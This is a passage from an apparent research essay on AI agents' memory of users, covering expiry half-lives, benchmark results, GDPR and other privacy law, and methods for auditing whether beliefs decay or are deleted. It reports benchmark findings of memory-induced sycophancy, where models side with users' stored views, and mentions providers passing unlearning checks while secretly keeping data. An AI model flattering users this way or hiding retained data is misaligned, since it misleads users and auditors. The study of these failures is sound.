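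An agent might be justified in guessing a user's mood from her late-night messages to answer her more gently, but probably not to price her insurance. Setting the guess to expire after two weeks wouldn't change either judgment, so an expiry date can't replace a justification. Age does affect the guess's reliability, because ten bad days in March are weak evidence of her mood in December.

The ChatGPT users in Dash's study had about 26 memory entries each and had asked for hardly any of them. Few people are likely to check such a list regularly, so supporters of expiry conclude that the software has to remove outdated entries. But a user who never deletes an outdated entry will probably never mark her allergy as permanent either. User inertia makes the choice of default more important, but it doesn't show which default is right.

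### Arguments against expiry

**Repeated questions.** Asking Ines to renew all 200 beliefs would take about five questions a week, which would soon tire her. But most beliefs can lapse without a question because little depends on them. If only 20 are worth asking about, the agent needs to ask about one question a fortnight, and it can wait until she makes a request that depends on the answer.

Expiry by default can put users' safety at risk. Suppose a wheelchair user tells her agent once that she needs step-free routes. If that belief expires, her next itinerary may include stairs, and she has to explain her disability again.

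Exempting such facts from expiry works if the software can identify them, but people often mention them in passing, as Ines did while asking for a recipe. A developer can make the exemption broad, because wrongly exempting a harmless fact does little damage to accuracy. A broad exemption does reduce privacy somewhat, since allergies and disabilities are health information.

Even a fact that never expires can be lost if the agent gives too much weight to a weak contradiction. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) describes a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. A memory system that updates too readily could conclude that the user is no longer allergic. The agent should drop a fact of this kind only when the user clearly says that it has changed.

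Under the 90-day limit in the guide by Amazon's employees, someone who uses an agent only each spring to prepare a tax return would find every year that it had no records about her. Not counting the time she is away would be a mistake, because her circumstances change as much in a year as a daily user's do, and last year's job and address may both be wrong. The agent could instead keep the old records out of use until she returns, then show her the relevant ones together and ask whether she is still self-employed and still rents out a room, which she could answer in one reply.

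A short decay schedule makes the agent less accurate about anything that rarely changes, as the earlier Brier scores showed. This is a decisive argument against using one short period for everything, but not against a schedule that gives lasting traits a long half-life. Such a schedule depends on correctly sorting lasting traits from those that change, and a developer who doubts the sorting should lean towards slower decay where a wrongly kept belief does little harm.

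### When a true belief spoils the answer

All of these arguments assume that memory goes wrong because beliefs get old. A memory can also be fresh, true and out of place.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 500 items. Each item had a question and 4 to 16 memories about an invented user, and the researchers put the memories in the model's instructions. Two hundred items tested for cross-domain leakage, where a memory from one part of the user's life distorts an answer about another. Another 200 tested for memory-induced sycophancy, where the model sides with a belief or self-image in the user's memories instead of answering objectively. Answering the other 100 well required the memories, so a model could not do well overall by ignoring them.

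The median failure rate was 53% for leakage, 97% for sycophancy (97.8% in the detailed results), and 16.5% for items that needed memory. The table shows some of the models.

| Model | Leakage failures | Sycophancy failures | Failures to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4.0% |
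| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 91.0% | 100% | 12.0% |

The researchers searched for hard items, so these rates do not mean that memory spoils half of all ordinary answers. One language model wrote candidates, another scored how badly three target models failed on them, and the search favoured those that caused the most failures. The researchers then tested the best candidates on three more models and removed those that only weak models failed. People checked that every item in the final set was plausible.

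The scoring was also strict. For leakage and sycophancy, each model answered each item three times, and one bad answer counted as a failure. A model that fails 53% of items could therefore give bad answers as little as 22% of the time. Most of the models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

When Pulipaka and colleagues randomly swapped memories between items, leakage failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so the harm came mostly from particular memories being paired with particular questions. The main experiments did not vary the age of memories, so they provide no direct evidence that expiry would help.

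The researchers tested a blunt filter that passed on only memories whose wording was similar enough to the question. As they raised the required similarity from 0% to 60%, leakage failures fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. When a separate language model chose the memories instead, failures to use helpful memories rose only from 19% to 27%. Leakage fell to 31%, but sycophancy hardly changed. Expiry would also be a blunt filter, because a memory's age has little to do with whether it suits the question.

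*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) more cleanly separates whether a preference is true from whether it should guide an answer. It contains 1,227 pairs of situations built around 45 preferences. Within each pair, the preference remains true and the request is identical, but the preference should guide the answer in only one situation. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In one situation she has plenty of credit on her wristband, and in the other she can afford only coffee from the self-serve urn.

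Eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, first chose among four written replies and got both situations right in 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs. When they wrote their own answers, they got both right in 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs and used the preference in both situations in 71.0% to 92.0%. Claude Opus 5 picked the urn coffee from the list of replies, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

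That answer is not obviously wrong, since someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might prefer to wait. The scoring also left out pairs in which a model offered one option for each circumstance, which is sometimes the most useful response. A language model graded the written answers. The true rate of misuse may therefore be lower, but these doubts would have to apply to most of the pairs to change the overall conclusion.

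Even a perfect decay schedule would not change the PairPref results, because every preference in the test is current. Neither a smaller memory nor a relevance check reliably helped. With five related memories instead of 16, four of the five models tested chose the preference-based reply more often when it didn't fit. The relevance check judged the preference relevant to both situations in 98.6% of pairs. A prompt explaining the difference between a true preference and an applicable one worked better, raising GPT-6 Astra's success in writing its own answers from 17.9% to 26.8%.

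Being outdated and being applied in the wrong context are therefore separate faults. The tests of unannounced change in earlier sections show that models rely on outdated beliefs, and expiry can help with those. It can't help when Ines asks for a wedding speech and gets four lines because she likes terse answers. The agent needs to know where a belief applies as well as how likely it is to be true, and nobody has measured which fault causes more bad answers in everyday use. Until someone does, PersistBench is weak support for expiry by default, even though its subtitle is about when models should forget.

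### What data-protection law requires

European law makes it hard to defend keeping all personal data forever, although it doesn't set a half-life. Article 5 of the GDPR, which Malta's regulator, the IDPC, reproduces in *Data Protection Principles*, requires organisations to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay. They may keep data that identify a person for "no longer than is necessary" for the purpose for which they process the data.

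Both duties depend on what the data are for. The UK's version of the law, as quoted in guidance from its regulator, the ICO, requires data to be up to date only "where necessary". "Ines cycled to work in January" can stay accurate as history even though "Ines cycles to work" went out of date in September. Under the same guidance, organisations should label opinions in their records and note relevant changes in the underlying facts. An agent's record would come close to this if it labelled inferences and stored the date when evidence last supported each one.

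Under Recital 39 of the GDPR, organisations should set time limits for erasure or periodic review, so a provider could check a belief regularly instead of deleting it. Article 25 requires organisations to process, by default, only the data they need, which limits both the amount of data and how long it is stored. A provider that kept everything and offered a delete button would struggle to meet that requirement.

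Inferences generally count as personal data in the EU, though the case law is not entirely consistent. In *YS* (2014), the Court of Justice held that the legal analysis in a residence application was not itself the applicant's personal data, but in *Nowak* (2017) it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. Wachter and Mittelstadt argued that rulings like these left inferences with weaker protection than the data they are drawn from. In 2022, in case C-184/20, the court treated information that indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation as sensitive data. By the same reasoning, an agent's guess that a user is depressed could be health data even if the user never mentioned their health, and the provider would then need a specific legal ground, such as the user's explicit consent.

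Loomba and Leong explain that California's privacy law treats inferences as personal information when a business draws them to build a profile of a consumer, and that it gives people a right to correct inaccurate information. Covered businesses must also tell people how long they intend to keep each category of information, or how they decide. They may not keep it longer than reasonably necessary for the purpose they disclosed. A provider could satisfy the notice requirement with a long retention period if it can justify the length.

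Regulators have begun to discuss agent memory specifically. Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, published the most detailed guidance in February 2026. It suggests expiry periods for long-term memory, strict retention periods that differ by category of data, and routines that clear "unused or outdated entries". A developer who cleared every unused entry would delete Ines's allergy, which is unused but not outdated. The AEPD also distinguishes switching memory off from prompting the agent to disregard what it has stored.

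France's note is more tentative. CIANum suggests that developers could limit the size of memories and let their contents expire automatically or be replaced by newer information, which might also keep them more accurate. A size limit is even less selective than a time limit about which beliefs it removes, because a month of heavy use could push out a fact from the month before. The ICO's *Tech futures*, a January 2026 report that the UK regulator describes as its early thoughts, warns that agents may infer sensitive data unintentionally and process more data than a task needs. A legal summary on Mondaq adds the risk that one wrong item in memory can undermine accuracy at scale.

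None of these documents recommends a number of days or tests how expiry affects the answers people get. Together, they support time limits that vary by category much more strongly than a single limit for everything.

### A policy for six attributes

The table shows one possible policy for a personal assistant that works only for its user. The half-life for introversion comes from personality research, and the others are judgements.

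| Attribute | Default | Half-life | Action at expiry | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut allergy, stated | Keep, with the user's consent to store health data | None | No expiry; confirm about once a year | A missed allergy could put her in hospital |
| Low mood, inferred | Use in the current conversation; store only if she opts in | One week, towards her own usual level | Delete after a month without asking | It passes, and asking about it may be unwelcome |
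| Cycles to work, stated | Let it fade | Six months | Ask before the next travel plan | A new job or an injury can end it in a day |
| Likes terse answers, inferred | Let it fade, and store the setting it applies to | One year | Offer a short and a longer answer | Mistakes are cheap and her choice is good evidence |
| Political leaning, inferred | Do not store | Years, if she asks the agent to keep it | Delete unless she renews it | It is sensitive and invites flattery |
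| Introverted, inferred over many months | Keep at modest confidence and let her see it | About 34 years | Review yearly instead of waiting for expiry | It rarely changes, but the first guess may be wrong |

A half-life alone can't settle whether a belief should expire by default. An agent's belief about a user's political leaning, for example, would probably stay accurate for years. The reasons to drop it are instead privacy and the PersistBench results, in which models gave in to the user's stored views on an average of 93% of the ideological items. A user who is tired of explaining her politics might still want the agent to remember them, and the policy lets her ask it to.

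People could reasonably disagree about how quickly the agent should stop assuming that Ines cycles to work. Suppose its confidence starts at 0.95 and decays toward the base rate of one user in 20, and it asks her once its confidence falls to 0.5. With a six-month half-life, it asks in December, six months after she last mentioned cycling. With a one-year half-life, its confidence in December is still 0.69, so it plans another bicycle ride. The agent with the shorter half-life finds out about her change of job, but it also asks more questions of every user who still cycles.

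Users also differ on whether an agent should remember their low moods. A user with recurring depression might want her agent to remember past episodes so that it can point out early signs of the next one. Another would find that intolerable. Storing nothing without consent suits the second user and requires only one decision from the first, provided that the agent offers the option when she isn't already struggling.

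Safety and privacy conflict in the case of the allergy. Claude's default of not storing health information puts privacy first. Under the policy in the table, the agent instead asks the user for consent when she first mentions the allergy, which interrupts her in the middle of a recipe.

The inference that Ines is introverted is the hardest to justify keeping. Wachter and Mittelstadt's test would require a reason why the agent needs the label, and "to personalise answers" is a weak reason for a lasting judgement about someone's character. The agent could instead store the narrower observation that Ines usually turns down large parties, which she can check against her own experience and correct.

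## Auditing whether beliefs decay as promised

A schedule could give the agent's belief about Ines's low mood a half-life of one week and delete it after a month. She couldn't tell from the replies whether that had happened, because an agent that kept the belief without mentioning it might write the same replies as one that had deleted it. An auditor needs to check whether the software follows the schedule, whether expired beliefs still affect answers, and whether the schedule suits the beliefs. A company can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, it could enforce a 90-day limit exactly while an old summary kept an expired belief in use, and 90 days could be the wrong limit for a belief about an allergy.

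Research on agent memory has focused more on retrieval and writing than on auditing. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works by the stages of memory they address. It found 269 that covered retrieval and 200 that covered writing, but only 88 that covered auditing, 66 forgetting, and 27 rollback (undoing what a bad memory caused). Works that cover a stage don't necessarily test it. The counts aren't a census, but most of the searches targeted work on governance, so the real imbalance is probably at least as large. It is shrinking, though, as the share of works that cover forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

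### Checking the software against its schedule

An auditor can recalculate what the agent's confidence should have been on any date and compare it with the figure the software used. This requires a log for each belief with

- its source, including whether the user stated it and which messages support it;
- the dates of storage and last support;
- the starting confidence, base rate and half-life in force at the time;
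- each refresh and its cause;
- each occasion when the belief entered a prompt, with its confidence then;
- its expiry, and what the software did with any copies.

Ding and colleagues propose a similar record, with a history of sources, a field for whether the record may decay, and a link to the decisions it influenced. They found that most memory systems explicitly represent only the content.

The table shows an invented log for the belief that Ines's mood is low, with a half-life of one week and a usual level of 0.1. A refresh restores the belief's starting confidence.

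| Date | Event | Cause | Logged confidence | Correct confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Stored | Inferred from late-night messages | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 20 March | Refreshed | She mentioned cancelling plans | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 27 March | Refreshed | The software retrieved the record | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 3 April | Used in a prompt | She asked for weekend ideas | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The mistake is that a retrieval triggered the refresh, and retrieval should not restart the decay. An auditor can find this by checking the cause of the refresh, but not from the last logged figure alone, because 0.40 is the scheduled value one week after a refresh.

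Waiting for a six-month half-life to pass takes six months, so a developer can run the real software on a simulated clock instead.

1. Load invented beliefs with known dates, sources and confidences.
2. Move the clock to the day before and the day after the agent should stop using each belief, and record which beliefs reach the prompt.
3. Between jumps, retrieve some beliefs, have the agent repeat others, and have the invented user confirm a few. Only the confirmations should restart a clock.
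4. Run the job that merges old memories, and check that each summary keeps the date of its oldest source.
5. Compare one jump of 60 days with 60 jumps of one day. Under exponential decay, the results should match.

The last step catches a nightly job that skips a day or runs twice. This error could occur in software that multiplies scores once a day, as SurrealDB's does, but not in software that calculates decay when it reads a record. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh also tested expiry in simulated time.

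A simulated clock tests only the parts of a system that use it. A search index or another company's agent would keep using real time.

### Accounts that differ in one trait

A belief can be logged as expired on schedule while a copy of it still influences answers. An auditor can test for this by creating two accounts with the same invented history, except that one includes a trait the other lacks. After the belief about that trait should have expired, the auditor sends identical requests from both accounts. Graders who don't know which account each answer came from then count how many answers fit the trait.

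If the belief has gone, the two shares should be about equal. The number of answers needed from each account type (each "arm" of the test) depends on the size of the difference the auditor wants to detect:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and m is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The auditor needs about 390 answers per arm to tell 60% from 50%, about 1,570 to detect a five-point difference, and about 40 to detect a 30-point difference.

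These figures assume independent answers. If each account answers ten questions and answers from the same account have a correlation of 0.1, the auditor needs 1.9 times as many answers, or about 740 from 74 accounts per arm.

Finding no difference doesn't prove the belief has gone. With 390 answers per arm and equal shares, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about -7 to +7 percentage points. An auditor should also include a third set of accounts in which the belief is current. If those accounts don't show the trait either, the questions can't detect it.

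Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested deletion in *AfterDeleteBench* using pairs of invented histories. In one version of each history, a user told the agent a secret code, the software wrote a summary, and the researchers then deleted the original message. In the other version, the user never mentioned the code. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, for the code in 200 pairs. It gave the right code in 68% of the histories where the user had mentioned it and in none of the others. When the researchers also removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted message, the model never gave the right code.

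This shows that the test works, but we can infer little about commercial products from the 68% figure. The summaries joined the original messages together, so most contained the code verbatim. Saleh and colleagues also didn't test an agent that kept the original message, so the figure doesn't measure how much deletion reduced recall.

A model can recover a secret even when the summary doesn't contain all of it. In another experiment, memory held only the three parts of a code, in separate records, and a public rule for joining them. Three models reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases. When one part was missing, they never gave the full code but often revealed the other two parts.

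Scoring errors can also hide a leak. Two of the models scored zero when the prompt requested one answer format and the scoring program expected another. An auditor who saw only those scores would have passed both models, although about three quarters of their raw replies contained the secret.

An audit should also check that unrelated beliefs remain. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), requests to forget changed nothing in most memory systems, and one basic system stored the request as another memory. The memory system LangMem instead deleted facts that nobody had asked it to remove, including a user's street address.

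### Removing one memory at a time

A paired test can show that an expired belief still matters without showing which record is responsible. The removal test in CAPTURE, the system that Hossain and colleagues built against planted beliefs, works on individual records. After the agent answers, the software takes out one of the memories it cited, generates the answer again and measures the change:

influence = score of the original answer − score of the answer without the memory

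A separate model scores how well each answer suits the user. The software tests up to three cited memories per answer. If removing a memory makes no difference, the software drops it from the explanation. A memory that repeatedly makes no difference becomes less likely to be retrieved.

The test is informative but far from exact. Independent annotators marked which memories were necessary for each answer, and the influence score ranked a necessary memory above an unmarked one 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Explanations also matched the annotators' choices better with the test, scoring 0.79 instead of 0.58 on a scale that penalises both missing and superfluous memories. The test adds about a second and 1,070 tokens to each answer, so an auditor might run it on a sample of answers.

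The main weakness of using a removal test to check expiry is duplication. If "cycles to work" appears in both a belief record and a summary, removing only one leaves the other in place, so neither appears to have any influence. An auditor should therefore remove every known copy together. The test also can't detect a belief that the model holds in its weights or infers from the current message.

### Where an expired belief survives

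Summaries are the most obvious place to check for beliefs that should have decayed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted codes in 50 histories and deleted the original messages. About 20% of the codes could still be recovered from summaries, roughly the same as with no deletion. Rewriting the summaries, dropping them or blanking out the code all reduced this to zero. Those methods work only if the software can find every copy. A random code is easy to search for, but a sentence such as "has been finding things hard lately" could carry a belief about the user's mood without using the word "mood".

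Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, tried to make deletion work without finding every copy of the deleted data. Their system encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of everything in the model's context when it wrote that memory. Destroying one message's key makes every later summary based on that message unreadable, even in earlier backups. An attacker with all the files and current keys recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each memory had its own independent key, and none with the new system.

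The method also destroys memories that have nothing to do with the secret. If the system forgets a random share p of messages, a memory written from f messages survives with probability (1 − p)^f. At p = 1%, that is 96% for a memory based on four messages and 27% for one based on 130. In the experiments, forgetting 1% of messages erased 73% of the memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. This loss would be much harder to accept for routine expiry than for an occasional request, because a schedule could destroy some keys every day. The system can write new summaries from the remaining messages, but it should keep the old dates so that stale beliefs don't appear recent.

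**Embeddings**, the lists of numbers that software uses to search memories by meaning, can preserve a belief after its text is deleted. Many databases only mark a deleted embedding as unavailable and leave it in the file. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) reconstructed text from these remaining embeddings. One pass of the reconstruction model took about 31 milliseconds per record and came within 2% of the best quality achieved with more passes. The paper proposes encrypting the embeddings, discarding the key on request and issuing a signed certificate of deletion. The signature shows who certified the deletion, but not whether another copy of the key exists.

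**Raw conversations** let the agent infer the belief again. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied long conversations containing clues to 456 secrets, spread across messages that each seemed harmless. For example, a contract might name a firm, a filing its owner, and a dinner booking the owner's spouse. For each secret, the researchers deleted the message that stated it, then ten more chosen by a language model. Between 39% and 76% of the secrets could still be recovered, depending on the memory system and model.

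The assistant often seemed to have forgotten the secrets. In one configuration, it answered only 4% of the questions using its normal search, but recovered 54% of the secrets when given the surviving evidence directly. The search had failed to find that evidence, and a differently worded question might find it. Zhang and colleagues deliberately provided plenty of evidence for every secret, so most facts about real users would probably be harder to reconstruct.

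An agent can still properly use an expired belief, unlike a secret, to answer questions about the past, such as how Ines's spring went. Auditors testing expiry should therefore ask the agent about both the past and the present.

**Copies in other agents** expire on their own schedules. If Ines's assistant tells a travel-booking agent that she cycles to work, the booking agent's copy is unaffected when the assistant's expires. The assistant could send the belief with an expiry date and the date evidence last supported it, and keep a list of recipients to notify. Even within one memory, updates often fail to reach the entries that depend on them. Ding and colleagues cite a test in which current systems carried an update through to dependent entries only 3% of the time.

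Beliefs about a user may also end up in **model weights**. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user has left that setting on. Business and education accounts are exempt by default. One remark about a commute would probably leave no recoverable trace in a large model, but a belief that did enter the weights would have no expiry date.

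**Fresh inferences** come from the current message, so there is no stored record to delete. If Ines writes at two in the morning that she can't face tomorrow, a model may answer as if she is in a low mood, regardless of what happened to the belief from March. Paired accounts separate this effect from memory because both receive the same new message, and any inference from it should affect both equally.

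### Reading the model's picture of its user

A model can infer things about a user without writing them down. In the 2024 paper *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes to estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of an open Llama 2 chat model, and displayed the estimates beside the conversation. Changing the internal representations also changed the model's answers, which is stronger evidence that the model used them than the probes' success alone.

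Later work has used similar readings to study information that doesn't appear in a model's answers. A probe that Guo and colleagues trained in 2026 still detected a user's current preference when the model answered with an old one. Ding and colleagues describe work in which rephrased prompts could recover a concept from the internal representations of models that had supposedly unlearned it.

An auditor could apply a probe to the two sets of paired accounts. If the probe could distinguish the accounts that once had the trait, some trace must have reached the model, even if no answer had changed yet. This could be more sensitive than grading answers, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only for open models. Nobody seems to have tried it on expired beliefs. The auditor would also need to test the probe on new users, since it might learn an accidental difference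 between the accounts.

### Verifying that a model has unlearned something

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. In 2020, Sommer and colleagues proposed a way to verify this removal. Before the company trains on their data, users add an unusual pattern to it and pair the pattern with a chosen answer. After asking for deletion, they show the model the pattern and count how often it gives that answer.

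Suppose the pattern works 80% of the time if the data are still in the model and 10% of the time if they aren't. If it works in at least five of ten tries, the user concludes that the data remain. The user would then miss retained data about 0.6% of the time and mistake deleted data for retained data about 0.2% of the time.

An auditor of agent memory could plant an invented preference in a test account in the same way, let it expire, and then ask questions that would reveal whether the agent still held it. But a company that recognised the planted preference could delete it and keep everything else. Ding and colleagues cite work showing that a dishonest provider can pass unlearning checks while secretly keeping the data. They also report that when a model is trained in several stages, proper unlearning depends on the order of those stages, which most agents with long memories don't record.

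A June 2026 paper described verifying deletion in searchable agent memory as a largely unaddressed problem. Saleh et al. and Zhang et al. published tests that October, but both concern deletion on request. A test of gradual decay would also have to check that a belief's influence shrinks at the promised rate before it disappears.

### Whether the half-lives are right

To judge the schedule itself, an auditor has to group beliefs by how long ago they were last supported and check whether the agent's confidence in each group matches the share that are still true.

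The pattern across ages can show what has gone wrong. In this invented example, the agent starts with a confidence of 0.9, the base rate is 0.3 and the schedule has a half-life of 180 days.

| Days since last support | Stated confidence | Share true if the half-life is really 360 days | Share true if only 75% were right at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 90 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
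| 180 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| 360 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 720 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

If the half-life is too short, the agent's confidence is accurate for new beliefs but too low for older ones, and the developer should lengthen the half-life. If the agent draws poor conclusions in the first place, the error in its confidence is largest when a belief is new and shrinks as the belief ages. In that case, the developer should lower the starting confidence.

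The company can find out which beliefs are true by asking a random sample of users, as it does when fitting a half-life. Asking 100 people about each kind of belief in each age range gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and asking 400 halves it. With six kinds of belief and five age ranges, the smaller sample requires 3,000 questions, which is manageable for a company with millions of users.

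A survey question that reveals what the agent believes, such as "Do you still cycle to work?", invites the user to agree. "How do you usually get to work?" avoids this. To check a belief about preferred answer length, asking users to choose between two replies of different lengths is probably more reliable than asking them to describe their preference. Some questions, such as one about a past low mood, may do enough harm that the company should leave them out of the survey.

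Counting complaints instead of asking a sample of users would give badly misleading results. Suppose a company has a year-old belief on file about each of 1,000 users, and 550 of these beliefs are false. If one in ten of the affected users objects, the company receives 55 complaints. A company that treated silence as agreement would conclude that 94.5% of the beliefs are true, when only 45% are. Counting only users who gave feedback can make the beliefs look less accurate than they are. If five other users confirmed that the beliefs about them were true, only 5 of the 60 responses, or 8%, would be positive.

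A random sample has a milder version of this problem, because some people won't reply. If 60 of 100 users answer and 27 confirm the belief, the best guess is still 45%. But the true share in the sample could be anywhere from 27% to 67%, depending on how the other 40 would have answered.

The sample must also include expired beliefs. If a company asks only about beliefs still in use, it can find those it kept too long but will miss any it dropped too soon. Under a 90-day limit, the belief that Ines has an allergy would expire before anyone thought to ask about it.

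### Who can check

| Auditor | Does the software follow the schedule? | Do expired beliefs affect answers? | Are the half-lives right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Only if she can see dates and refreshes | Sometimes, if she notices | Only for her own beliefs |
| Company | Yes, from logs and a simulated clock | Yes, including the model's internals | Yes, by asking a sample |
| Regulator | Yes, with the company's logs | Yes, with test accounts or access to the system | Yes, if the company has measured them |
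| Outside researchers | Partly, by waiting in real time | Yes, with enough test accounts | Only with volunteers |

Memory pages can be incomplete. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* says that ChatGPT's memory summary "does not necessarily include every detail or source that Memory can reference." ChatGPT may also list sources below an answer, including past chats, saved memories, files and connected e-mail. This list can help users notice that an old belief is still in use, but only after it has influenced an answer.

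OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes separate settings for saved memories and for information that ChatGPT draws from past chats. A user who checks only one source can easily miss a belief held in the other.

Users can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers, but the MemCut results show why the reply is weak evidence. The answer is the same whether the search missed a record or the record is gone.

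Ding and colleagues compared the public documentation of four assistants and found that it described ways to view, edit, delete or switch off memories, but rarely a way to find which other memories were based on a given one. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is unusually open because it keeps memories in files that the user can read. But these files only show what the agent may read, not what affected an answer.

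European users can request a copy of their personal data, which may reveal records that a memory page leaves out. The copy can be incomplete, as noyb alleges in its dispute with SCHUFA. It also can't include unstored guesses that the model makes anew in each conversation.

The company has the best access but also the most to lose from a bad result. Outside researchers are more independent, but they can't see the logs or advance the system's clock, and the company may change the model halfway through a six-month test. Researchers should run both sets of accounts at the same time so that any change affects both. The recent deletion studies avoided these difficulties because the researchers installed or built the memory software themselves, so their results don't show how well forgetting works in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

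A regulator can combine the two approaches by demanding the logs and then comparing them with accounts that the company doesn't know are tests.

### Evidence about beliefs that should be gone

A record that proves an agent dropped a belief can also preserve that belief. CAPTURE moves dropped beliefs to an audit log that the agent can't search, and they return only if the user explicitly corrects the agent. An auditor could use the log to check every removal, but the company would still have the record of Ines's mood, much as SCHUFA still has its records of old debts. Ding and colleagues describe a more extreme design, a ledger in which nobody can change or remove an entry. This is excellent for auditing, but it makes deletion requests impossible to carry out.

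Leaving the claim out of the log helps only a little, because an entry like "Inferred from messages after midnight, half-life one week" still suggests a low mood. Replacing the claim with a hash, a code calculated from its text, doesn't hide it well either, because anyone can hash a list of common traits and look for a match. To stop agents from writing deleted facts back into memory, Saleh and colleagues used a hash that also depends on a secret key. An audit log could use the same method, and destroying the key after the audit would make the codes useless for identifying beliefs.

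An auditor can avoid much of the conflict by using invented users. Their records can stay on file without harming anyone's privacy, and they are enough to test whether the software follows its schedule and whether expired beliefs still affect answers. Only choosing the half-life requires expired beliefs about real people.

If the company keeps old data only for users who agree, the sample may be biased. Those users may have steadier lives than others, or less that they want forgotten, so half-lives based on their data could be too long for everyone else.
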